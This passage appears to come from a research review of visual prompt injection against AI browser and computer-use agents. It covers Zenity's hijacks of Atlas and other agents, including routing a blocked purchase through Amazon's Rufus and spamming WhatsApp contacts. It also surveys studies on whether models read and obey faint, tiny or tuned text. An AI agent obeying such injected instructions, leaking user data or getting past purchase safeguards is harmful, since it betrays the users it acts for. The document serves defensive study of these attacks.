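Brave makes a competing browser and was building its own agent when it examined Comet. Willison was sceptical of that project too, remarking that "those in glass houses shouldn't throw stones". He doubted that anyone could build a safe agent of this kind, and said Brave's advice to separate the user's instructions from page content was much harder to follow than it sounded.

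Brave's position gives it a reason to select striking attacks and describe them in strong terms. There is less reason to doubt the attacks themselves, since the vendors have not disputed them. Perplexity acknowledged the Reddit attack, Opera reproduced the attack on Neon, and Mozilla confirmed the one on Tabstack. Brave's posts report no such confirmation for Fellou or for the Comet screenshot attack, so the evidence for faint text has less vendor confirmation than the evidence for hidden page text.

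In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Brave's Sahib says that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's security recommendations in its AI browser, ChatGPT Atlas. OpenAI launched Atlas on the day Brave published the screenshot attack, so those recommendations would have to come from Brave's earlier work. Nolan quotes OpenAI's security chief describing safeguards in Atlas, but the quoted comments don't credit Brave.

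### Zenity's attacks on browser agents

In August 2026, Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, presented a larger set of attacks at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* lists the targets as Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Microsoft Edge. Zenity says its "PleaseFix" class of attacks reached every major agentic browser it tested.

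Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* describes two experiments with Atlas. In one, the researchers asked it to sign up for a newsletter through a link on X. The linked page contained instructions for the agent, which opened the user's logged-in WhatsApp account and invited every contact to sign up too. The attack could therefore spread to any contact who used a similar agent.

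In the other experiment, Atlas added a shipping address to a signed-in Amazon account and put a tablet in the basket. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, which covers the same research, the address was the attacker's. OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing the purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did.

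Gulf News calls the instructions in the WhatsApp experiment "hidden" but doesn't explain how the researchers hid them. It defines prompt injection in general as hidden instructions in content, so "hidden" may mean only that the user never looked at the page. It also doesn't say whether Atlas received the text from a screenshot or from page code. Faint text may have played a part, but this account doesn't establish that.

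The attack on WhatsApp hardly needed faint text, because the user had handed the sign-up to the agent and had no reason to open the page. According to Gulf News, the researchers focused on getting past the product's filters and the model's caution. They exploited filters that caught only English-language threats, mixed their instructions with the user's real request, and told the agent that it was in a test environment with invented WhatsApp users. Faint text helps with none of this, except perhaps where a filter must extract text from an image before checking it.

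Faint text could be more useful to an attacker in some of Zenity's other demonstrations. Notebookcheck reports that an email or calendar invitation was enough to hijack an agent without a click from the victim. The recipient may well open the email, and an instruction in ordinary text might reveal the attack.

Zenity reported its findings to OpenAI in January 2026. In August, SecurityWeek reported that the flaws remained unpatched and that there was no easy patch, because the attack relies on the product's intended ability to read pages and act across the user's accounts. According to Gulf News, OpenAI said it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year and extended them to browsing in the newer ChatGPT app. Both statements can be true, since stronger protections can make an attack less likely to succeed without preventing it. The researchers considered Atlas the best protected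 of the products they tested. By then, OpenAI had announced that it would discontinue Atlas on 9 August.

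## Whether models can read faint text in a screenshot

Brave's attack on Comet didn't show whether the model read the faint words itself or got them from OCR software. Other researchers have given models images of faint text and tested only whether the models could read it. Large recent models usually can, even when the text is only 2% darker than a white page, if the letters aren't too small.

### Six models and a transparent overlay

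The most detailed figures come from the Android study by Zhang and colleagues. They used a transparent window to draw the phrase "This is a line of text" over a phone's screen at five opacities from 2% to 20%, then checked whether each model could extract the phrase from the screenshot. The table gives the number of successes in 20 trials for each combination of model and opacity.

| Model | 2% | 5% | 8% | 10% | 20% |
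|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| GLM-4V | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

There were only four failures in 600 trials. Three of them came from AutoGLM-Phone, a lightweight model with 9 billion parameters.

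Black text at 2% opacity is 5 levels darker than a white page. An appendix reports that GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro, GLM-4V and Qwen3-VL-Plus read even fainter text in every trial, at a difference of 1 level, the smallest that an ordinary image can hold. Claude Opus 4.5 needed 2 levels, and AutoGLM read the text in only 30% of trials at that difference.

Zhang and colleagues also tested text that differed from its background in colour but not in brightness, so its contrast ratio would be close to 1:1. When only one colour channel changed, every model except AutoGLM could read such text reliably at a difference of a few levels. AutoGLM needed 11 or 15 levels, depending on the channel.

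### Limits of the Android test

The phrase contains no instruction, so the table measures whether the agents can transcribe faint text, not whether they would follow it. In a separate demonstration, Zhang and colleagues combined faint text with other weaknesses in AppAgent, one of the agents, to make it run a harmless command on the computer controlling the phone.

The phrase is also short and easy to guess. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) found in *Reading or Guessing?* that vision-language models transcribing Ancient Greek and Arabic editions can produce fluent text that the page doesn't support. When the researchers altered characters on the page, every model strayed further from the printed text than traditional OCR systems did. A model is unlikely to produce "This is a line of text" without seeing any of it, but it might make out half the letters and guess the rest, so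 random strings would have been a stricter test.

Twenty successes in 20 trials are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 83%. The repeated trials were meant to capture random variation in the models' output, and they give little evidence of how the result would change with other phrases, fonts or backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues don't report the font size, the text colour or the question they put to the models. The question could matter because a model asked to transcribe everything on a screen may report words it would overlook while booking a flight.

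The attack needs a malicious app on the phone, which limits who can carry it out. But a model should read the text equally well on a web page that displays the same colours, because the pixels are the same.

The study doesn't establish that people would miss the text. Zhang and colleagues state that no human subjects took part, and the appendix contains no test with people. They cite a 1968 paper by Campbell and Robson for their 5% visibility limit, but that paper measured how well people see striped patterns, not text.

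Research on contrast sensitivity doesn't support a single cut-off, because the visibility of a faint pattern depends on its size. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports that human sensitivity peaks at about 4 to 6 cycles per visual degree, where a cycle is one light and one dark stripe. At 64 pixels per degree, which the paper describes as typical of modern displays, each stripe is about 5 to 8 pixels wide. In good laboratory conditions, people can detect such stripes at contrasts below 1%. Black text at 5% opacity on white has a contrast of about 6% on the scale used in these experiments. A person looking for a large heading at 5% opacity could therefore probably see it, but strokes one pixel wide would be close to the limit of human vision.

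### Earlier tests with near-white and near-black text

OCR software could read faint text before vision-language models became common. In *Simple Transparent Adversarial Examples*, Borkar and Chen (2021) embedded text in 40 images and submitted them to Google Cloud Vision's OCR service. They report that in 90% of the images, the service read text that "time-limited humans" missed. One example used 11-pixel lettering in RGB 245, 245, 245 on white, a contrast ratio of about 1.09:1.

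Borkar and Chen adjusted the colour and size of each text until the software could read it and, in their judgement, people couldn't, so the 90% figure isn't a success rate for faint text in general. They don't describe a test with participants. But their result makes it plausible that Comet used OCR, as Chaikin and Sahib suspected.

In March 2025, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, tested vision-language models on text hidden in three ways:

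- text at 25% opacity over a picture
- near-black text (RGB 5, 5, 5) on black, a contrast ratio of about 1.03:1
- near-white text (RGB 250, 250, 250) on white, a contrast ratio of about 1.04:1

Each model had to output only the instruction in the image, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the hidden text exactly. The paper charts the success rates without exact numbers, and reports that most models kept high rates, especially with the near-black and near-white text. Several small models read the instructions but rarely obeyed them.

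The near-white result agrees closely with the Android table, because black text at 2% opacity on white appears as RGB 250, 250, 250. Guessing is a less likely explanation here, since the hidden text was longer and more specific than "This is a line of text". However, the question revealed that there was an instruction to find.

The models apparently had more trouble reading text at 25% opacity than near-white text on white, even though the former usually has much more contrast. This is probably because pale letters on a plain page are the only variation in that area, while letters over a photograph have to be distinguished from its edges and textures. A result for a blank background therefore may not hold for a product photo.

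### Where reading breaks down

In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) varied contrast more systematically, using four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one test, a model had to read a single word on a white background at different contrasts and font sizes. As the text became paler, accuracy fell sharply over a narrow range of contrast rather than declining steadily. The position of that range depended on the model and the font size.

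This pattern fits the Android results. If each model has its own threshold, text at 2% opacity was probably well above the threshold for the four models with perfect scores and close to it for AutoGLM. The pattern also means that Zhang and colleagues' percentages may not apply to smaller letters.

Ide and colleagues also had the models answer 100 questions about short passages, with the text in six shades of grey from almost black to RGB 240, 240, 240 (equivalent to black at about 6% opacity). Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 0.745 across the six shades, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct answer. The other three models scored about 0.05, so they could barely do the task.

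In another version, one wrong word was solid black and the rest of the passage was grey. As the grey became paler, the share of answers containing the wrong word rose from 24% to 36% for IDEFICS2-8B and from 19% to 25% for LLaVA-Vicuna-7B, but only from 4% to 6% for Qwen2-VL-7B. A weaker model that can't read the pale text may rely on whatever is easiest to see, which would make faint instructions less effective against it.

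### Why a model can read what a person misses

A model receives the same pixel values whatever the lighting or viewing distance, but a person sees the light a display emits plus any light it reflects. At 2% opacity, letters emit about 4.4% less light than the white page around them. If reflections add as much light as the white page emits, that difference falls to 2.2% of the total. Distance also affects what a person sees, because letters look half as tall from twice as far away. Users also tend to look only at the part of a page they need, while the model's software processes every patch of the image.

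Other experiments contradict Zhang and colleagues' stronger claim that models process all pixel information "indiscriminately". *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) describes images containing two texts, one formed by contours and the other by shading. People read the shading text with 96.3% accuracy, but none of six models exceeded 1%, even with guidance in the prompt. At a lower resolution, where the contour text was illegible, the models read the shading text well. They were therefore able to read it, but the sharper contour text seems to have prevented them from doing so at the higher resolution.

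Models don't always see low contrast better than people. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues showed eight small open models images of filtered noise and asked whether each contained a pattern. The models were mostly less sensitive than people to coarse patterns, although some were more sensitive to fine ones. The wording of the question also changed the answers. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (2025) reports a similar weakness with coarse patterns in many computer-vision models. So a model's advantage over a person is probably greatest for small, sharp letters and may disappear for large, soft-edged ones.

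### What can still erase the text

Models struggle to read small letters even at full contrast. In *Hawkeye*, Tang and Shin (2026) generated 50 pages of Snellen charts, the letter charts that opticians use, and asked models to transcribe them. Most of the commercial models kept at least 90% character accuracy down to a text height of about 5 pixels. That limit was 6.3 pixels for GPT-5 and 7.2 for GPT-4o. At 4 pixels, accuracy was 27% for GPT-6 Astra and 11% for GPT-5.

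These figures suggest that shrinking a screenshot can protect an agent from the seller's line about the extended warranty. Capitals in an 8-pixel font are a little under 6 pixels high, a size most of the models could read in solid black. Reducing the screenshot from 1920 to 1280 pixels wide leaves them a little under 4 pixels high, and at that size even GPT-6 Astra misread most characters. The line is also at 3% opacity, which should make it even harder to read. Zhang and colleagues tested faint text and Tang and Shin tested small text, but neither study tested text that was both.

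The limit is higher for photographs of real objects. Tang and Shin asked people to film packaging, books and other items while walking backwards, and found that accuracy began to fall when the text was about 20 pixels tall. Blur, viewing angle and video compression degrade this kind of text. Text that a seller adds to a product photo with editing software avoids some of these problems, so its limit may be closer to the limit for the charts.

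Guessing also becomes more of a problem as text degrades. On the filmed objects, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL transcribed 57% of the words correctly, but inserted 1.83 extra words for every word present. A model may therefore misread a badly degraded instruction as a different one, or fail to read it at all.

JPEG compression represents each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a mixture of patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. Letters only 5 levels darker than the page produce weak patterns, and heavy compression rounds most of them to zero. JPEG files also often store colour at a lower resolution than brightness, so text that differs from the page only in colour is especially easy to lose. AppAgent's capture code, which Zhang and colleagues reproduce, saves screenshots as PNG files, so saving them did not degrade the text. None of these studies measured how much compression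 makes faint text unreadable.

Coarse patches can have a similar effect to scaling, because several small letters share one patch. Tang and Shin enlarge each image threefold before passing it to their own model, a modified Qwen3-VL with patches of 16 × 16 pixels. This spreads each letter over more patches, though it adds no detail.

An agent may be able to get around some of these limits. Tang and Shin showed each model an image only once, without zooming or rereading, and note that models do substantially better when they can reason about the image in several steps. This takes one to seven minutes per image, so an agent is unlikely to do it for every screenshot.

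## Whether models obey faint and tiny text

A model that can transcribe a faint sentence may still ignore the instruction in it. Goodside's off-white square and Brave's attack on Comet show that models have obeyed such text, but neither shows how often. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three commercial models followed an injected line at different contrasts, sizes and positions while the user was asking for something else. Two of the models stopped obeying the line as it became paler, but the third kept obeying it about as often.

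### The test

Chen and colleagues took 100 images from DocVQA, a collection of scanned documents with questions about them. In each trial, they gave the model a document, a real question about it, and access to a tool, such as one that transfers money. They instructed the model to call the tool only if the user's request explicitly required it. At the top of the image, they added one line of text meant to make the model call the tool anyway.

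A tool call is a structured message that names a function and its arguments, and the software around the model then runs that function. An attack counted as successful only if the model called the exact function and arguments the attacker specified, in a format that the software would run. It counted as a failure if the model only said it would make the transfer, or wrote the call as ordinary code.

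A second AI model searched for effective lines by repeatedly rewording them based on the target's replies, with up to 1,600 attempts per image. At full contrast, the search succeeded on 47% of images for Claude Opus 4.7, 47% for GPT-5.5 and 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An image counted as a success if any line worked, so these rates apply to an attacker who keeps trying. Without the search, plain-language instructions modelled on those in *VPI-Bench* succeeded in 0%, 9% and 18% of cases for the same three models, in that order.

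### Contrast

Chen and colleagues put the injected line on a background strip and lowered the contrast by fading the strip from black towards the colour of the page. Their "effective blend value" appears to be the strip's pixel value, from 0 for solid black to 238 for a grey close to the page colour. They don't state the colour of the letters, but it must be light, because the black strip gave the highest contrast. The contrast ratios in the table assume pure white letters.

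| Effective blend value | Contrast ratio with white letters | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21:1 | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| 102 | 5.7:1 | 40% | 40% | 77% |
| 128 | 3.9:1 | 26% | 30% | 82% |
| 178 | 2.1:1 | 0% | 13% | 82% |
| 200 | 1.7:1 | 0% | 7% | 82% |
| 238 | 1.2:1 | 0% | 0% | 77% |

With 100 images per setting, Gemini's variation between 77% and 85% could easily be chance. The drops for the other two models are far too large to be chance, although a model with zero successes in 100 trials could still have a true success rate of about 3%.

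Most of the text in the table isn't faint. White letters on a black band are conspicuous, and most people could still read them at 2.1:1, where Claude Opus 4.7 had already stopped obeying. An attacker would have to leave these lines in plain view to target Claude, but could fade them to 1.2:1 for Gemini and they would work almost as well.

Even the palest setting has more contrast than the faintest text in the Android study. A strip with a value of 238 differs from white by as much as black text at about 7% opacity, while the Android overlays went down to 2%. It is unknown whether Gemini would obey a line that faint. Chen and colleagues also didn't ask people whether they noticed the line, and a pale grey band across the top of a document might attract attention even if the words on it didn't.

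An earlier experiment found a similar difference between models. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) added text to 18 medical images of malignant lesions, telling the model to report that the organ looked healthy. The user asked the model only to describe the image. With large, high-contrast text, Claude 3 Opus missed the lesion in 69% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 58%. With dark grey letters on near-black, a contrast ratio of about 1.13:1, the figures fell to 14% and 33%. Without any added text, the two models missed 35% and 17% of lesions, so the faint text seems to have had no effect on Claude 3 Opus and a modest one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Faint text misled GPT-4o and Reka Core about as often as conspicuous text did.

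GPT-4o's result shows that insensitivity to contrast isn't limited to Gemini. It also makes it unlikely that OpenAI's models have always ignored instructions in pale text, although reporting that an organ is healthy is much easier than producing an exact tool call.

### Size and position

Chen and colleagues tested font sizes separately, so the text in this table was small but not faint. Their default setting, "Automatic", makes the sentence fit on one line.

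| Font size | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 7% | 5% | 76% |
| 10 pixels | 9% | 13% | 76% |
| 12 pixels | 12% | 34% | 71% |
| 14 pixels | 19% | 35% | 88% |
| 16 pixels | 24% | 43% | 82% |
| 20 pixels | 32% | 42% | 65% |
| 24 pixels | 32% | 39% | 70% |
| Automatic | 47% | 47% | 85% |

Gemini again obeyed at nearly every setting. GPT-5.5's rate rose sharply between 8 and 12 pixels and then changed much less. Claude's rate kept rising up to 20 pixels.

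In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) turned 1,000 harmful requests into images of black text on white, 1024 pixels square, and told each model to follow the instructions in the image. Mistral Large 3 complied with 15% of the requests at a font size of 6 pixels, 68% at 8 and 74% at 10, with little change at larger sizes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 1%, 11% and 22% at the same three sizes, and with 16% to 19% at larger ones.

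The steep part of each curve probably reflects whether a model can read the letters, and the level part how likely it is to obey text it can read. Mistral's and Claude's compliance rates both levelled off at about 10 pixels, but at very different values. Halving the contrast of 20-pixel text changed no model's compliance rate by more than about three percentage points, presumably because the text was still easy to read.

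Claude Opus 4.7 doesn't fit this pattern in Chen and colleagues' test. If it could read the line at 10 or 12 pixels, legibility can't explain why its rate more than doubled between 12 and 20 pixels. But the scanned documents may have been larger than 1024 pixels, and scaling them down could then have made a 12-pixel line hard to read.

The line's position also affected how often models obeyed it. When Chen and colleagues moved it from the top of the image to the centre, the success rate fell from 47% to 18% for Claude, from 47% to 0% for GPT-5.5 and from 85% to 63% for Gemini. At the left and right edges, the rate was lower still for Claude and Gemini, but GPT-5.5 obeyed the line in 14% and 6% of cases. The seller's line about the extended warranty is in the middle of a product description, so its position, as well as its size and colour, would make models less likely to obey it.

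### Faint text without a competing request

Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, tested the size and colour of text injected into photographs from COCO, a standard image collection. They sent each photograph to GPT-4 Turbo without any text from a user, so the injected text only had to override the model's default behaviour of describing images. An attack succeeded if the model produced a set phrase instead of a description.

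In bright purple letters, sized to fit the image, 12 different wordings succeeded in 73% to 100% of trials. The researchers then took the eight most effective wordings and shrank the text:

| Font scale | Successes in 800 trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.15 | 8 | 1% |
| 0.20 | 80 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 214 | 27% |
| 0.30 | 303 | 38% |

Nagaraja and colleagues consider the attack unreliable below a text scale of about 0.3, but it wasn't reliable at 0.3 either. The success rate was still rising at that point, and the same wordings had worked in at least 90% of trials in the earlier test, where the text started at a scale of 1.0 and shrank only as needed to fit. The scale is a multiplier that the paper doesn't convert to pixels, so this threshold can't be compared directly with the 8 to 12 pixels at which the other studies found a sharp rise.

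For the colour tests, the researchers matched the text to its background and then made it slightly lighter or darker. The most effective method gave all the letters one colour, the average of a fairly uniform area made 20 levels brighter. On the dark patch the paper uses as an example, a change of that size produces a contrast ratio of about 1.3:1. This method succeeded in 41% of trials, or 64% when the text also named the objects in the photograph and told the model to ignore them. The longer text succeeded in 52% of trials at 15 levels and in 18% with no brightening.

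Matching each letter to the patch behind it worked less well, peaking at 19%, or 25% when the text was spread over several areas. Blending each pixel separately never exceeded 10%. These methods make the text harder for people to see, but the photograph's texture also shows through the letters, which then lack the consistent outlines the model needs. Nagaraja and colleagues describe the pixel-blended text as imperceptible to people but report no test with participants.

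The tests are mainly evidence of how paleness and text size weaken an instruction that a model would otherwise follow. The 64% figure is not the chance that faint text will hijack an assistant, because GPT-4 Turbo had no question to answer and the text only asked it to produce a harmless set phrase.

### Failing to read and declining to obey

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 may have stopped obeying the pale line because they couldn't read it, or because they read it but didn't treat it as an instruction they should follow. Chen and colleagues recorded only whether the models made the tool call, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

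The strict definition of success makes a reading failure more plausible than it may seem. If the arguments of a tool call contain 40 characters and the model has an independent 99% chance of reading each one correctly, it gets all 40 right about 67% of the time. At 95% per character, that falls to about 13%. A slight loss of legibility could therefore eliminate most successful attacks, even if the model roughly understood the instruction and tried to comply. Smaller text has a similar effect. GPT-5 needed letters about 6 pixels high to transcribe eye charts with 90% accuracy, and capitals in an 8-pixel font are slightly shorter than that.

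Failure to read the text is a less likely explanation in the middle of the contrast table. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model in the same series, correctly transcribed a short phrase on a phone screen at 2% opacity, a contrast of 1.04:1. This doesn't prove that Opus 4.7 could read the line at 2.1:1, because the phrase was easier to guess than a tool call and its size is unknown. But a model that can read such faint text would normally have little trouble at 2.1:1 unless the letters were very small.

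There is also direct evidence that models ignore text they can read. GPT-5.5 never obeyed the line in the centre of the page, where the letters should have been about as legible as at the top. The attack worked on Claude Opus 4.7 in 4% of cases with a fixed wording and in 47% with the wording found by the search, in the same colours. Gemini obeyed far less often when a system prompt told it to treat text in images as data, although the pixels hadn't changed.

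In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) put false statements on surgical videos, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes warned that the text didn't match the footage. In a smaller test with ten clips of bleeding, an overlay claiming there was no bleeding reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 77%, while small red text reduced it only to 87%. The smaller text may have been harder to read or less convincing, but this experiment doesn't separate the two explanations either.

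Chen and colleagues suggest that models may treat text in an image as data because they have had less training in following instructions from images than from typed text. That would explain why plain-language instructions worked so poorly even at full contrast, but it doesn't by itself explain why paler text works even less well. A bold banner at the top of a page may resemble an official notice, while pale text resembles a watermark or a stray scanner mark. A model trained to resist injections might also have learned to distrust text that someone seems to have hidden. No experiment has tested either explanation.

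To test legibility, the researchers could ask each model to copy out the line from the same images at every contrast setting, and count only exact copies. If Claude copied the line correctly at 2.1:1 but never made the call, it must not be treating the line as an instruction to follow. If it got characters wrong, poor legibility would explain at least some of the failures. However, asking for the line draws the model's attention to it, and a model answering a question about an invoice might miss text that it could have read. Asking the model to copy the whole page would reduce this problem.

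The answer affects how long the protection is likely to last. If the two models couldn't read the line, later versions with better vision could be more vulnerable. If they read it and declined to follow it, better vision wouldn't matter much, but an attacker might find a wording they would follow.

### From scanned documents to agents

It isn't clear whether Chen and colleagues repeated their search for effective lines at each contrast, size and position, or reused the lines that had worked in bold text at the top of the page. Repeating the search would have taken up to 1,600 queries per image for every setting. If they reused the lines, the zeros show that text written for a conspicuous banner fails when it is pale, and an attacker who searched for wordings at low contrast might do better. Some of the decline could also come from stopping the search as soon as a line worked once, since the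 same line might not work again.

Chen and colleagues supplied the image as part of the user's message, as in Brave's attack on Comet. An agent's own screenshots usually arrive as tool results, which developers train models to give less weight than the user's words. Chen and colleagues expect their attack to be less effective when the image is in a tool result, but they didn't test this.

Unlike a scanned document, a web page also has menus, pictures and advertisements, and the attacker rarely controls the top of the screen. The attacker also doesn't know what the user will ask. To test the effect of a different question, Chen and colleagues took lines of text they had developed for one document and put them in another document with a different question. The success rate fell from 47% to 30% for GPT-5.5 and from 85% to 56% for Gemini. Those rates are still high enough to be useful to an attacker,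 but the lines were in full contrast.

Newer versions of two of the models were already available when Chen and colleagues published their results on 7 September 2026. *PainterBench* (2026) gives release dates of 9 July for GPT-5.6 Sol and 24 July for Claude Opus 5, and *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 under 22 September. No one appears to have published tests of these models with faint instructions yet. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) reports success rates of 54% to 63% for another kind of visual injection, but it tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash.

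## Experiments with whole web agents and with people

In the tests of reading and obeying, a model usually received one image and gave one answer. For an attack on a web agent to succeed, the agent has to come across the injected text during a task, treat it as an instruction, and then click or type correctly. Researchers have tested this since 2024, but mostly with text that was either invisible or easy to see. The success rates they report mean little unless the reader also knows how visible the text was, what the agent received as input, and how far the researchers followed the attack.

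### Low-opacity form fields

In *EIA*, Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested an Environmental Injection Attack, which adds an extra form field to a web page. The attacker must control part of the site's code, for example through a corrupted software library that the site's developers use. A message in or next to the field presents it as the place to enter the user's data. A script sends the attacker whatever the agent types, then removes the field so the agent can continue with its task.

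The target was SeeAct, a hybrid agent that decides on each action in two stages. In the first, it receives only the screenshot and describes the next action in words, including any text to type. In the second, it also receives the page's HTML and picks the element to act on.

Liao and colleagues tested the agent SeeAct on 177 steps from tasks on saved copies of real websites. Each step required the agent to enter personal details, such as a name or an email address. The attacker's field was injected into the page with an opacity of 0%, so its text reached SeeAct only through the HTML. With GPT-4V as its model, SeeAct typed the user's details into the attacker's field in 70% of steps when that field was a copy of the real one placed just above it. This was the highest rate in the test. The rate was 4% when the same kind of copy was at the bottom of the page. These results are for hidden text,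 not faint text.

Liao and colleagues also tried to obtain the user's whole request, which might include travel dates, a route and an email address. At 0% opacity this never worked, because SeeAct had already decided from the screenshot what to type. At 20% opacity, the attack succeeded in up to 16% of steps with GPT-4V (about 28 of 177), but still never worked with two open LLaVA models. The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-4V's better reading and instruction-following. However, one of the LLaVA models completed only 10% of the steps correctly even without an attack, so little can be concluded from its result.

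This is fairly direct evidence that a web agent can act on low-opacity text because the text appears in its screenshot. The HTML contained an instruction at both opacities, so the different results probably came from what was visible in the screenshot. The screenshot therefore exposed SeeAct to a risk that the page code alone did not. That follows from SeeAct's design, however, and an agent that uses the HTML to decide what to type might have leaked the request even at 0% opacity.

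The text was also not very faint. Black text at 20% opacity on white has a contrast ratio of about 1.6:1, and 20% is four times the visibility limit that Zhang and colleagues cite in their Android study. Liao and colleagues chose 20% opacity by trial, so that the agent could read the text but people would not easily spot it. They acknowledge that someone watching the page could notice the change, and that the extra field sometimes left an odd blank space.

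An attack counted as successful if SeeAct chose the injected field and typed text that closely matched the target. The researchers ran each step on a saved page with invented personal data. They found that SeeAct usually carried out the next step correctly, so a user would have had little reason to suspect a leak.

### Pop-ups, messages and emails

Pop-up attacks, which Yanzhe Zhang, Tao Yu and Diyi Yang introduced in November 2024, use conspicuous text. According to Cao and colleagues, the experiments measured only whether agents clicked on the pop-ups, not what happened afterwards.

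VPI-Bench, a benchmark by Cao and colleagues, has 306 cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. The malicious instruction is in a pop-up on the first three sites and in a message or email on the other two. It might tell the agent to upload a file containing bank details, or to delete files. The agents worked with mock files or a Google Drive account created for the tests, and could carry out the whole attack. Three language models read the log of each run and voted on whether the agent had attempted the malicious task and whether it had completed it. The majority vote was right about attempts in 98 of the 100 logs that the researchers labelled by hand, and about completion in 95.

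The attacks succeeded in up to 51% of trials against computer-use agents and up to 100% against browser agents. The 51% is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Messenger, where computer-use agents were tested on only 13 cases, each run three times, so it represents 20 successes in 39 trials. On the BBC imitation, the same agent never completed the malicious task.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in both groups. It worked from screenshots as a computer-use agent, and as a browser agent it ran in Browser Use, an open-source framework that also provides page code.

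| Platform | Computer-use agent: attempted | Computer-use agent: completed | Browser agent: attempted | Browser agent: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 47.8% | 31.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Booking.com | 59.4% | 36.7% | 100% | 98.3% |
| BBC News | 19.4% | 16.7% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Messenger | 59.0% | 46.2% | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| Email | 38.5% | 37.2% | 41.7% | 36.7% |

The browser agent was far more vulnerable on three platforms, but less vulnerable on Messenger. The difference can't be attributed to page code, because the two agents had different malicious tasks and Anthropic's computer-use software included its own defences against injection. The results for DeepSeek-V3 are clearer evidence about page code. The model accepts only text, yet as a browser agent it attempted every malicious task on Amazon, Booking.com and the BBC. The instructions were in the HTML as well as on the screen,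 so the model could follow them without seeing the screen.

VPI-Bench measures how often agents obey instructions that anyone looking at the page could read. Cao and colleagues leave concealing the instructions from users to future research. The rates are also specific to older models. In *Repeat-After-Me*, instructions in the same style succeeded in at most 18% of cases against three newer models.

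On the benchmark's email platform, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the malicious task in 97% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in only 17% when the user had asked for a summary. Most of the malicious tasks there involved sending an email, which fits naturally into replying. This finding probably applies to faint text too, so an attacker who makes an instruction faint would still need to fit it to the user's request.

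### From the model's output to actual damage

Agents often attempt a malicious task without completing it. Cao and colleagues also tested UI-TARS, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to operate graphical interfaces. It attempted the malicious task in 79% of the Amazon cases and completed none. In one run with messages, it wrote that it would look in some notes for the user's bank account number, but it never opened them.

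Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, measured these losses stage by stage. Their attack used no words. They trained a picture, 700 × 500 pixels in size, to make a particular model produce a command, and put it on a web page that the agent visited. The commands included copying a private security key and switching off a network service. Across 600 cases with five openly available models, the results were:

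| Stage | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The model's output contained the attacker's command | 84.5% |
| The agent's software accepted the output as the intended action | 47.0% |
| The files or services changed as the attacker intended | 20.3% |

Checking only the model's output would have given four times as many successful attacks as checking the computer. In some of the successful attacks, the agent ran the malicious command and then went back to the user's task.

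The same proportions may not hold for faint text. How many attacks fail after the model's output depends on how well the agent operates a computer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Browser Use completed nearly every malicious task it attempted on Amazon, Booking.com and the BBC, so fewer attacks may fail at this stage with more capable agents.

### Text tuned to be inconspicuous

The attacker in Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentTypo*, is a seller who can change only their own product pictures and descriptions, much like the seller with the warranty line. A program adds an instruction to a product picture and searches for the position, size, colour, contrast and transparency that minimise this score:

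score = −(similarity) + 10 × (image distance)

To measure similarity, the program has several vision-language models describe the altered picture, then calculates how close in meaning their descriptions are to the injected instruction, with 1 as the closest match. The image distance is LPIPS, which uses neural networks trained to agree with human judgements of how different two pictures look. Identical pictures have a distance of 0.

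The factor of 10 gives stealth considerable weight. If bolder lettering raises the distance by 0.05, it adds 0.5 to the score, so the program selects it only if it also raises the similarity by more than 0.5.

Another part of the system rewrites the instruction in up to 20 rounds, based on how the target agent reacts. Li and colleagues tested the complete attack with 77 malicious tasks on a classified-ads site, a shop and a forum. In some tasks the attacker tried to make the agent report a wrong price or email address, and in others to make it add an item to the basket or post a comment. They counted an attack as successful only if it worked in all three runs.

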